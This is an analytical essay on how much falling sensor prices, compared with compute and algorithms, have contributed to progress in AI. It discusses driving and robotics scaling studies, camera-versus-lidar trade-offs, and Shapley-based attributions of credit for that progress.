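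For cameras, lidar and robots, this report has to use an invented example. Suppose an hour of usable recordings costs $50, including $5 for sensors. If the sensors were free, the cost would fall to $45, and a developer with a fixed budget could buy 50/45, or about 1.11, times as much data.

Suppose the model's error is proportional to D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of data. Free sensors increase D by a factor of 1.11, which multiplies the error by 1.11^(−0.3), or about 0.97. The error therefore falls by about 3%.

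More generally, let q be the sensors' share of the cost per usable hour and p the fraction by which their price falls. Then

new data ÷ old data = 1 / (1 − qp)

new error ÷ old error = (1 − qp)^β

where β is the exponent, 0.3 in the example. The two fractions multiply, so a large fall in price does little if sensors were a small part of the cost. If sensor prices fell by 26%, as Hesai's average did in a year, the example would give the developer 2.7% more data and 0.8% less error.

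The result also depends on β, which is uncertain even for text. With the two values that Whitfill compared, 0.37 and 0.04, free sensors would cut the reducible part of the error by 3.8% and 0.4% respectively, and leave the rest unchanged.

The 10% share is an assumption, and it would have been too low when sensors were expensive. If a lidar lasts for 5,000 hours of recording and everything else costs $45 an hour, the lidar adds $15 an hour at a price of $75,000 and 4 cents an hour at $200. The lower price lets the developer buy a third more data for the same money, which reduces the error by about 8% if β is 0.3. But halving the price again, from $200 to $100, saves 2 cents an hour and has almost no effect.

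Even if sensor prices keep falling at the same rate, the benefit for training shrinks, and after a point the developer has to find savings elsewhere. For a robot, the obvious place may be the motors and joints. Hesai says the modules that move a humanoid robot make up more than half of the cost of its materials. The company sells these modules and has an interest in stressing their importance, but if the figure is about right, sensors account for less than half of the hardware cost, and operators' pay is an additional expense.

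### Recordings as a by-product

The calculation changes if customers have already paid for the sensors. Someone who buys a car with lidar pays for the sensor to get the driver-assistance features. If the manufacturer may keep some of the recordings, the sensor adds nothing to the manufacturer's cost per usable hour. In the example, that cost is $45 whether the lidar costs $75,000 or $200.

A lower price can still matter a lot because it determines how many cars have the sensor. If a price cut leads to 65% more cars with lidar, and the amount of usable data grows in proportion, then with an exponent of 0.3 the error falls by about 14%, compared with 3% if the sensors in a developer's own collection project were free.

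However, the manufacturer still has to spend $45 on every additional hour of data, so with a fixed budget it can't use more hours than before, no matter how many cars are on the road. But it can choose from a larger pool of recordings, selecting near-misses, snowstorms and strange vehicles rather than ordinary commutes. That could be worth more than the formula implies, because the formula gives every hour of data equal value. It could also be worth nothing if the manufacturer has no good way to recognise an unusual recording before paying to upload it.

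Hesai now sells Kosmo, a product designed specifically to record real places. It combines a camera with a lidar and turns the recordings into three-dimensional models, which robot developers can use for training in simulation. Hesai describes such models as one of the scarcest inputs for robots. The company delivered the first prototypes in July 2026 and had its first revenue from Kosmo by the end of September. The revenue shows that some customers will pay for sensor data in a convenient form, but it is too early to know whether the data makes their robots better.

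### ImageNet

ImageNet is a good test of the chain from cheaper sensors to better models because every step worked. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced the collection in 2009, using photographs that people had posted on the web for their own reasons. Cheap digital cameras had helped to make such photographs plentiful, and the researchers did not have to buy any of the cameras. The photographs were a by-product, like the recordings from customers' cars.

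The photographs were a by-product of other activities, but the researchers had to pay online workers to check what each one showed. Without those labels, nobody could have used the collection to train an image classifier in the usual way.

ImageNet became the basis of a yearly competition, which AlexNet won in 2012 after training on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The rules allowed five guesses per picture. AlexNet's guesses missed the correct answer about 16% of the time when it was trained only on the competition's data, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Both teams had access to the same labelled photographs, so neither cheaper cameras nor the labels can explain the difference.

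AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that looks for the same small patterns all over an image. Researchers had been developing such networks since the 1980s. AlexNet's developers added several improvements and trained it for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Training an equally large network on ordinary processors would have taken much longer. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet later fell 44-fold. That fall didn't depend on new photographs either, because researchers were still training on ImageNet.

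Cheaper cameras probably made a collection of this size affordable, an effect the competition could not measure. Without millions of photographs online, the researchers would have had to take pictures themselves or scan printed ones. They might have ended up with a much smaller collection, and a network as large as AlexNet might then have memorised its examples instead of learning anything general. On this view, sensors were a precondition for the 2012 advance, while the speed of later progress depended on methods and chips.

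ImageNet therefore supports the additive reading but gives little support to the share reading. It also suggests looking for the effect of cheap sensors in the years before an advance, when a type of data first becomes common, rather than in the price trend at the time of the advance.

### Language models

Models trained on text are the opposite case, because people typed most of that text and cheaper sensors would not have added to it.

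Some training text does depend on sensors. Books printed before computers existed have to be scanned, and transcripts of speech begin with a microphone. But one scanner can copy thousands of books, so its price is a small part of the cost of each one, and microphones were cheap long before anyone trained a large language model. Many current models also accept images and sound, which require cameras and microphones. For the text-trained core of these systems, though, the sensor term s in the earlier sum is probably close to zero, and it would stay there even if sensor prices fell much faster than chip prices.

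## Evidence from self-driving and robotics

Cars and robots have to learn from recordings of the physical world, so cheaper sensors should matter more for them than for language models. Written instructions for pouring water don't record how the hand, bottle and glass moved from moment to moment. Studies in both fields show that more recordings help, but it is much harder to tell whether developers have more recordings because sensors became cheaper.

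### Waymo's driving data

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the driverless-car company Waymo trained 84 transformers to predict how the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around a car will move over the next 11 seconds, given the previous 5. The models also predict the car's own path, so the same training helps them learn to drive.

The dataset covers about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of human driving. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million weights, which is very small compared with language models. Compute budgets ranged from around 10¹⁸ FLOP to more than a hundred times that.

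Prediction error fell with compute along the curve

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where C is training compute, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and L∞ is the irreducible error. For each budget, Baniodeh and colleagues also looked for the best number of weights N and training examples D:

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

A developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about 4.3 times as many weights on about 2.8 times as many examples. If compute for driving models grew 5× a year, as it has for frontier language models, the optimal amount of driving data would double each year.

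Driving models also need more data than language models. At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves compute for training on many more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so it takes a lot of driving data to cover enough rare situations.

It is less clear whether data or compute was the limit. More compute helped throughout the tested range, but the curve began to flatten. One possible reason is that the dataset was too small. Another is that its examples overlapped heavily, because the researchers started a new one every 1.5 seconds. They also suspect that the models received too little information about each scene.

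Only that last possibility directly involves sensor quality. The models received only what other software had extracted from camera images and lidar measurements: a list of positions, speeds and sizes, along with the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. A better sensor could have made the list more accurate, but Baniodeh and colleagues didn't vary the sensors or test richer inputs.

The study also tested whether lower prediction error led to better driving. Each model drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, and failed if it crashed or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose. Earlier studies often found that better prediction didn't lead to better driving, so this result is encouraging, though it comes from a simulation.

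A car with good sensors records other drivers as well as its own. In a smaller experiment, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car's own path. Every 10 miles of observing others was about as useful for training as 2 to 3 miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers.

The sensors therefore provide extra training data from driving the company has already paid for. These recordings all came from Waymo's vehicles, so the exchange rate may be worse for recordings from other companies' cars. A developer considering cheaper sensors would also need to know how much worse the recordings could be before they stopped being useful, which isn't known.

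### More demonstrations or more places

Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes tested separately whether robots that handle objects benefit from more demonstrations and whether they benefit from demonstrations in more places (*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, 2024). People used a hand-held gripper with a camera to demonstrate pouring from a bottle (with its cap on) into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

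The researchers varied the number of settings, each a different place with its own objects, from 1 to 32, and the number of demonstrations in each. They then tested a robot arm in eight new places with new objects.

Demonstrations in new settings kept improving the robot's performance, but extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per setting, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 settings. With 32 settings, the robot succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts at four tasks, including two that the researchers had added to test their advice on collecting data. Four people recorded all the demonstrations for those two tasks in one afternoon.

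For the mouse task, the robot scored about 0.93 out of 1 with 32 settings, and the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191. These figures imply that the shortfall from a perfect score is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of settings. The researchers fitted the curve to only six points and have not tested the prediction.

*Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation. Adding demonstrations in a fixed set of simulated worlds improved performance at first, but the gains levelled off. Adding more worlds kept improving performance, even with the same total number of demonstrations. Adding corrections for the robot's own mistakes raised performance above the plateau, so the content of a demonstration mattered as well as where it took place.

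Other results point the opposite way. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained robots in simulation and tested them on real objects. The robots got better at picking things up with more demonstrations, but the number of simulated environments made little difference. More types of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping in reality. Its explanation is that the added environments mostly changed how scenes looked, while the robot needed variety in shapes and in how objects respond to touch.

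*The Curse of Precision* (2026) also argues for more demonstrations. On three tasks, including fitting a peg into a hole, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, and the number needed rose steeply with the precision the task required.

These results are compatible because different failures need different kinds of training. A robot that fails because it has never seen a glass table needs recordings from more homes, while one that keeps missing a hole by a millimetre needs more practice at that hole. The Tsinghua group warned that more dexterous tasks might need more than 50 demonstrations per setting.

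How useful a cheap sensor is depends on where developers use it. They may gain little from recording another thousand hours in the same laboratory. They could gain a lot if the sensor is light enough to take into a thousand kitchens, although its weight may then matter as much as its price.

### Tens of thousands of hours

Since the Tsinghua study, developers have collected much larger datasets, and success has kept rising with more data. The table compares three of these studies. Its last column gives the exponent β that connects the first and last results, assuming failures fall in proportion to D^(−β), where D is hours of recordings.

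| Study | Recordings | Hours | Result | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) | Pool of robot-training data | 300 to 30,000 | 17.1% to 44.1% success | 0.09 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) | Hand-held grippers | about 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% success | 0.30 |
| Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale* | Head cameras worn by people | 1,000 to 20,000 | 0.30 to 0.71 average task completion | 0.29 |

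The exponents are rough, since each comes from two results and the tasks differ widely. *GE-Act 2.0* tested skills in unfamiliar situations without extra training, which may be why its exponent is so low. Its models also didn't all use the same amount of compute, so some of the gain may not come from data.

With these values, free sensors in the earlier example would cut failures by between 1% and 3%.

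The hours of data and their variety also rose together in these studies. Zheng and colleagues, at Nvidia, used 20,854 hours from 9,869 scenes, and a larger sample of those hours will normally contain more scenes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that controlled scaling studies are rare in robotics and recommends varying the amount and diversity of data independently.

The fitted curve in *EgoScale* needs some care too. Zheng and colleagues give the error in predicting human hand movements as

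L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

with D in hours. At 20,000 hours the formula gives a negative number, which is impossible for a squared error. It works if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the tested range. Even then, it would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the straight line must bend at some point. The more useful finding is that models with lower error on human movements also did better when they controlled a robot.

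Xiaomi's results give some idea of how data compares with compute. The company had over 100,000 hours of recordings but tested scaling with only about 20,000 because its compute budget was limited. Its researchers conclude that data is the main bottleneck, because adding data reduced prediction errors more than using a larger model did.

The tests on real robots don't support that conclusion as clearly. Training on eight times as much data cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%. Making the model four times larger, with the data held fixed, cut it from 39% to 21%, nearly the same proportion. A larger model also needs more training compute per example, so compute seems to matter about as much as recordings here.

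More recordings can also help with skills that appear in few of them. In *GE-Act 2.0*, one robot had fewer than two hours of its own recordings for each of six groups of skills. As the total dataset grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, the robot went from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding in five of the six groups. Recordings from different machines may therefore be less of a problem than the earlier warnings about mismatched sensors suggest.

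Generalist AI has the largest datasets but has published less about its tests. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and reports that errors fall predictably as the dataset grows. In the same announcement, the company said that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Five months later, it had expanded its collection to half a million hours for the next model.

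Generalist AI's *GEN-1* says that model still can't do everything, and The Robot Report notes that some jobs would need a success rate above 99% to be worth giving to a robot. Under the most favourable exponent in the table, raising the success rate from 75% to 99% would take about 45,000 times more data. More recordings of the same kind are therefore unlikely to be enough for such jobs, unless the exponent is much higher for a robot that specialises in one task.

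### Is it the sensor or the missing robot?

One way to record demonstrations is for a person to control a real robot remotely. This gives data in exactly the form the robot needs, but every hour of recording occupies a robot. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) shows that this is possible on a large scale, with about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of robot. The model's success rate improved consistently as the training data grew from 3,000 hours to about 20,000.

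A hand-held gripper lets developers record a task without a robot. A person does the task with the same kind of pincers that the robot will use, while a camera records the view. Generalist AI's version is wearable, and the company calls the pincers "data hands", according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a news report. A camera on the head of someone using their own hands is even cheaper, but the developer then has to work out how the hands moved and what a robot with different hands should do instead.

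The Tsinghua group compares these methods without giving prices, so the table below uses invented ones. It assumes a robot costs $50,000 and carries $1,000 of sensors, and that both last 5,000 hours. The gripper has a $400 camera and a $100 body, which both last 1,000 hours. The head camera also costs $400 and lasts 1,000 hours. People who wear the head camera are already at work, so they receive only a small extra payment.

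| Cost per hour of recording | Remote-controlled robot | Hand-held gripper | Head camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $30.00 | $30.00 | $5.00 |
| Sensors | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Other equipment | $10.00 | $0.10 | none |
| Usable share of recordings | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| **Cost per usable hour** | **$44.67** | **$33.89** | **$10.80** |

Only the 90% for the gripper is a real figure, from the Tsinghua group's own recordings.

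In this example, the gripper saves about $11 per usable hour, all of it from not needing a robot. The gripper's sensors cost slightly more per hour than the robot's because they wear out sooner. The head camera saves another $23, almost entirely on pay. If cameras were free, an hour with the gripper would cost 1.3% less.

Camera prices did matter, however. At the other prices in the table, the gripper is the cheaper method only if its camera costs less than about $10,000, so nobody would choose it to save money with a $40,000 camera. Once cameras cost well under $10,000, further price drops have little effect, as with lidar.

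The table also treats every usable hour as equally valuable, which favors the head camera. Suppose an hour of head-camera video were worth only a quarter as much as an hour with a robot, close to the ratio Waymo found for miles of watching other drivers. The head camera would then cost $43.20 for the equivalent of one robot hour and lose almost all of its advantage. The ratio for driving may not apply to robot hands. *HumanEgo* (2026) addresses this question directly by comparing human recordings with matching robot recordings, and it uses only 30 minutes of human video per task.

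Developers have also still needed robots. Xiaomi trained its model first on recordings from grippers, then on about 10,000 more hours, of which over 7,200 came from its own robots. Zheng and colleagues used only 4 hours of robot recordings, along with 50 hours of people doing similar tasks in front of matching cameras, to connect human movements to the robot's. After that preparation, plus one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of a new task, the robot folded shirts successfully 88% of the time. The human demonstrations still required tracking devices and gloves with sensors.

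Labelling can also become cheaper without any change in the sensors. An AI model wrote descriptions of all 100,000 hours of Xiaomi's gripper recordings in about two weeks. Xiaomi's researchers considered it impractical for people to divide that many recordings into steps and describe each step. Better algorithms and some compute therefore increased the amount of sensor data that the company could use.

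### Replacing a sensor with an algorithm

Algorithms can replace some of the sensors as well. The oldest example is measuring distance with two cameras. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the left and right images, and a distant one in almost the same place. If d is the difference in pixels, the distance is

Z = fB / d

where B is the distance between the cameras and f is the focal length in pixels. As an example, take cameras half a metre apart with f equal to 1,000. An object 20 metres away shifts by 25 pixels, and one 100 metres away by only 5. If the software measures the shift as one pixel too small, it places the first object at 20.8 metres and the second at 125.

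The software also has to match the same point in both images, which is difficult on a blank wall or in a hedge. Lidar doesn't have this problem because it measures distance directly. Since 2014, researchers have also trained neural networks to estimate distance from a single image. These networks rely on learned patterns in how scenes usually look, so they can guess where distance can't be calculated from geometry.

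Tomasello and colleagues trained a model to imitate a $75,000 lidar using camera images. The model learned to estimate distances and to predict where the lidar would return no measurement because an object was too far away or reflected too little light. The researchers also designed a version that combines camera images with data from the $600 Scala, so that the software fills in the detail the cheaper lidar misses.

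Robot recordings rely on the same kind of substitution. The gripper in the Tsinghua study has no separate position tracker, so software calculates its movement from the camera's images. This is cheap, but it fails in the dark and in front of blank walls. It also fails when a door or drawer fills the view, because the software may register the camera as stationary. The researchers therefore avoided tasks with drawers, and suggest that a better phone or a dedicated tracker could help.

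In *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues made a different compromise by using software to estimate hand movements from over 20,000 hours of ordinary video, even though the estimates would be noisy. They added 829 hours from an Apple headset that tracks hands accurately, but didn't report how much worse the model would have been without those hours. That comparison could have given some evidence of the value of a better sensor.

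When an algorithm can replace a sensor, their gains overlap. Suppose better software cuts the cost of measuring distance by 90%, and cheaper lidar also cuts it by 90%. A carmaker that needs only one of them saves 90%, not the 99% it would save if the two reductions compounded. The earlier sum c + a + s is correct only if the gains compound, so here it would count some of the benefit twice.

Falling sensor prices also reduce the reward for finding a substitute. In 2018, software that could imitate an expensive lidar might have saved a carmaker tens of thousands of dollars per car. When a lidar costs $200, the same software saves at most $200, and less if each car needs a faster chip to run it.

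### Cameras alone or cameras with lidar

Carmakers and driverless-car companies have disagreed about this choice for years. *A Survey of FPGA-Based Robotic Computing* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all driverless-car companies, including Waymo, Uber and Baidu, then used lidar at the core of their systems. Tesla was one of the few exceptions, as was PerceptIn, which makes low-speed vehicles and employed several of the survey's authors.

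Cost is part of the case for using only cameras. Every car needs cameras to recognise lane markings and other road users. If software can also estimate distance well enough from the images, lidar adds expense and power use for little benefit. Wan and colleagues report that on PerceptIn's vehicles, processing lidar data took longer than processing camera images. They tested at low speed, where a car has more time to react and doesn't need to see as far, so the result may not apply on a motorway.

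Supporters of cameras can also point out that a fleet without lidar is cheaper to expand, so the developer can collect more recordings from more places. The Tsinghua results suggest this could be valuable, at least if driving resembles handling objects in this respect. The developer could still put lidar on a few cars to provide training labels, as Tomasello and colleagues planned to do.

Using several types of sensor can be safer than relying on one because they fail in different ways. Cameras can misjudge the distance to a plain surface, while rain and snow can badly affect lidar. If each missed one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. The actual benefit is smaller because the failures are partly related; heavy snow, for example, impairs both. Still, a company that wants to remove the human driver has good reason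 to pay for a second type of sensor.

This argument has grown stronger as lidar has become cheaper. Hesai's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 show that many carmakers now consider the extra sensor worth buying. But regulations also influence sales, so the shipments are weak evidence about safety, and they don't show whether lidar makes the driving model learn faster.

Comparing accident rates between a company that uses lidar and one that doesn't wouldn't settle the question either, because the companies drive on different roads, with different software and different amounts of human supervision. A fair test would compare driving with and without lidar on the same roads, using equally well-developed software. Neither PerceptIn's comparison nor Tomasello and colleagues' experiment did that. My guess is that cameras alone are enough for many driver-assistance features, and that the case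 for lidar is strongest where no person is ready to take over.

Whether self-driving cars need lidar may not matter much for the claim about AI progress. If cameras are enough, better algorithms have made an expensive sensor unnecessary, and the remaining sensors were already cheap. If lidar is needed, its lower price has helped put driverless systems into more cars, but the effect on what models learn is still unmeasured.

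### Simulation and models trained on the web

Robots may also have improved for reasons largely unrelated to new recordings, such as simulation, which lets developers use compute to create experience. *MolmoB0T* trained on simulated demonstrations and then picked up real objects without further training. For that skill at least, the developers didn't need to record real-world demonstrations.

Simulation can still require sensors, because developers sometimes build it from recordings of real places, as with Hesai's Kosmo. One recording can then support any number of simulated attempts, and the developer's main cost is compute. If simulation keeps improving, robotics may come to depend less on sensor prices and more on chip prices.

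Another reason is training on data from the web. The Tsinghua group built its robot's training on DINOv2, an image model that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of photographs. The robot scored 0.90 on the pouring task, compared with 0.03 when the group trained the same network from scratch on the same demonstrations. The size of the DINOv2 model also mattered, as a smaller version scored only 0.66.

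A version of the robot's model that kept DINOv2 fixed and trained only the remaining parts scored 0.00. The robot needed both the general knowledge of images that DINOv2 had learned from web data and training that adapted this knowledge to the demonstrations.

*Motus2* (2026) shows the limits of web data more starkly. It compares models that received the same final training on five tasks requiring dexterous hands. The model that started from Wan, a general video generator, never succeeded. Adding training on head-camera recordings of people before the final training raised the success rate to 51%, and also adding training with robot data raised it to 84%. Each rate is an average over 20 attempts at each task.

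Xiaomi's results fall between these extremes. Its model was built on one already trained on images and text, and after training on robot data, it succeeded 26% of the time even without gripper recordings. The first 2,500 hours or so of gripper recordings doubled that rate. Generalist AI says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its half a million hours of recordings, which suggests that a developer with enough recordings may not need a model trained on the web, though few developers have that many.

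Cheaper sensors also contributed to web training, because image models, like AlexNet before them, learn from photographs that cheap cameras helped make plentiful. But a further fall in camera prices would not change what a model had already learned from those photographs.

None of the driving and robotics studies described here varies sensor cost while holding the method, compute and other costs fixed. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) comes close in one respect by varying the amount of head-camera video while keeping the robot data and later training the same. This can show how much the additional video helps, but not how much of it exists because cameras became cheaper.

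Tomasello and colleagues came closest to varying the sensors themselves. Adding a second camera reduced the error in estimated distance by about 19%, but this measures how well a finished system judges distance, not how quickly a model learns to drive.

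## Dividing the credit between compute and everything else

The simplest test of the share interpretation treats effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale the two factors add, so each one's share is its yearly growth in orders of magnitude divided by their combined growth.

Frontier training compute grows 5× a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. If algorithms improve 3× a year, they add 0.48 orders of magnitude, which is 41% of the combined growth (0.48 / (0.70 + 0.48)). If they improve 10× a year, they add 1.00, which is 59%.

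| Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30% | 70% |
| 3× | 41% | 59% |
| 5× | 50% | 50% |
| 10× | 59% | 41% |
| 20× | 65% | 35% |
| 50× | 71% | 29% |

These shares are calculated from published rates, and nobody has measured them directly. Algorithms have the larger share only if they improve by more than 5× a year. Every interval in the earlier table of estimates includes 5×, so the evidence doesn't show whether compute or algorithms contributed more.

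"Algorithms" here includes better data, as it does in most of the estimates, so a separate term for sensors would double-count any improvement in data that came from cheaper sensors. If algorithms improved 3× a year without any help from sensors, sensors would have to add a further 1.67× a year, a 67% gain, for the two together to match compute's 5×. In the hypothetical recording budget used earlier, a year's fall in lidar prices bought 2.7% more data, which is far less than 67%, although data and effective compute are different units.

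### Credit for gains that need both

That arithmetic doesn't work when a gain depends on scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and everything else.

Suppose more compute alone would improve a model by 2 units and better algorithms alone by 1, but both together would improve it by 5. The extra 2 units appear only when both factors change, and the credit for them depends on which factor comes first.

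| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then algorithms | 2 | 3 |
| Algorithms, then compute | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The Shapley method uses the averages, so it gives algorithms 40% of the credit. But if compute were frozen, algorithms would deliver only 1 unit, or 20% of the total. A reader who took the 40% as the share of progress that would remain under a freeze would overestimate it by a factor of two.

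With two factors, a Shapley split divides the extra gain from combining them equally, so the factor that does more alone also gets the larger share. A split that favours algorithms would therefore also lend some support to the frozen-compute reading. But "alone" here means running the algorithms that researchers actually found on the old amount of compute, and they would probably have found fewer if compute had really been frozen.

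Dividing the credit among three factors instead of two can change the result. Suppose a gain of 6 units appears only when sensors, algorithms and compute all improve. Each factor gets 2 units, so sensors and algorithms together get twice as much as compute. If we treat sensors and algorithms as a single factor, the split is 3 and 3, even though the gain and its causes are the same. The share reading compares two factors with one, so counting the factors separately favours it.

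### Counting photographs separately

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the Shapley method to published image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Theirs is the study behind Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They modelled accuracy as

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data. Measuring compute and the number of training images relative to AlexNet's, they estimated

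C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

The years stand in for better algorithms. As an illustration, take an imaginary classifier from 2022 with 1,000 times AlexNet's compute and the same number of images. The equation predicts these accuracies:

| Algorithms | Compute | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet's | 61% |
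| 2022 | AlexNet's | 81% |
| 2012 | 1,000 times AlexNet's | 75% |
| 2022 | 1,000 times AlexNet's | 85% |

Algorithms alone raise accuracy by 20 percentage points and compute alone raises it by 14, but together they raise it by only 25, because accuracy has less room to rise as it gets higher. In the earlier example, the two gains reinforced each other instead. Algorithms get 82% of the credit if they are added first and 42% if they are added second, for an average of 62%.

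The equation also makes a year of better algorithms worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. The Shapley method averages only over interactions in the equation, so here it can't account for algorithmic gains that grow with compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the shares for eleven pairs of well-known classifiers. The table gives six of the pairs, with ViT-e and BiT-L as the later models.

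| Change | Algorithms | Compute | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no growth |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no growth |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu judge the two about equally important.

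The share reading depends almost entirely on the last column. Algorithms have a larger share than compute only in the two pairs where the number of images didn't grow. In the other nine, compute has a larger share than algorithms alone but a smaller share than algorithms and images combined, in one case by only half a percentage point. Someone who relabelled images as sensors could therefore claim that all eleven pairs support the share reading.

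The relabelling would be wrong, because a count of images doesn't show why there were more of them. Developers might have had more photographs because cameras or storage became cheaper, or because they searched more of the web. The count also doesn't measure sensor quality. If sharper cameras produced more useful photographs over time, the equation would attribute the benefit to the date, and so to algorithms.

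The data share is also the least certain of the three. The dataset was too small to estimate the effect of more images precisely, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions that kept the constants close to zero. Without these assumptions, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values. The estimate for algorithms is uncertain too, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving about every nine months and a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. However, repeating the calculation on a different scale of accuracy changed the shares by less than 3 percentage points.

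They also show why a single target score is a poor basis for dividing credit. More compute can easily bring an old classifier up to a low score, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but the same classifier might need so much compute to reach a very high score that algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. In their calculations, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target accuracy of 60% but only 0.67 months for 88%.

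### When more text counts as compute

Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation to language models from 2012 to 2023, and their results favour compute more clearly. Using the Shapley method, they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

Their "compute" share combines larger models with more training text. This is reasonable because processing more text takes more compute, but Erdil and Besiroglu counted extra images separately. The next table separates model size from text. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) are the older family of designs that includes the LSTM.

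| Change | Larger model | More text | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 49% | 46% | 5% |

Scaling gets 81% of the credit for the change from the 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 49% if the extra text is counted separately. The share credited to algorithms includes gains from better text, as does the study's yearly rate.

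The same study also divides the credit using growth rates. Since 2014, algorithms had produced an extrapolated 22,000× gain, while training compute had grown about a million-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain, far less than the 81% for GPT-3 or the 95% for GPT-2.

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. GPT-2's training run was much larger than that of the transformer in the table, but it came only a year later, so algorithms had little time to improve. Compute will tend to get more of the credit in pairs that end with an unusually large model.

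The Shapley shares may give algorithms too little credit. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have made large amounts of compute easier to use, in which case some of the credit for scaling belongs to its design. Developers also introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so the records contain few cases where one changed without the other. I would put more weight on the direction of this result than on the 60% to 95% range. Even the direction applies to text prediction before 2024, not to later reasoning models.

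### Time saved at work

For more recent models, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) bases the split on useful work. It gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a task from their own profession, such as interpreting a statistical test or revising a business report. Some worked without AI and the rest with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and participants earned double for good work.

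Each year of progress in the models, measured by release date, cut the time taken by about 8%. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%. Merali combined the two results as follows, using the natural logarithm of time:

- total yearly progress: 0.083
- progress from compute, which grew about 6.1× a year: 0.048
- remainder, attributed to algorithms: 0.035

In the abstract, compute accounts for 56% of the gain and algorithms for 44%. In the discussion, the shares are 58% and 42%, which fit these numbers slightly better.

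The difference between 56% and 58% is tiny compared with the statistical uncertainty. The effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31, so an effect this large could easily appear by chance even if compute made no difference. Even treating the total as exact, a 95% interval for compute's share would run from about −50% to 170%. The experiment therefore can't show whether compute contributed more than half.

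The two estimates in the subtraction also come from different groups of people. The trend over time includes the workers without AI, whom Merali treated as having a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% may come from having any AI at all. The compute estimate uses only people with AI and doesn't hold the release date fixed. Models with more compute tend to be newer, so this estimate may include some gains from better methods. These problems bias compute's share in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

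Compute's share of the credit also depends on what one measures. On analytical tasks, AI models working alone scored about half a grade higher, on a scale from 0 to 7, for each tenfold increase in compute. People assisted by AI did equally good work regardless of the model's compute, partly because people made the best models' answers worse. Compute would therefore get a large share of the credit for the models' own answers but almost none for the assisted work.

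Merali's remainder, the share of the gains not credited to compute, covers better network designs, software and training data, and even users learning to work with AI. The participants used text chatbots, so better sensors could have saved them little time. Even if the experiment had used robots, the remainder would have included the benefits of better sensors without separating them from the other gains.

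### Old programs on new computers

People compared the contributions of hardware and software to progress long before large language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records for logic-problem solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, industrial planning problems and some kinds of machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms get between a third and a half of the credit.

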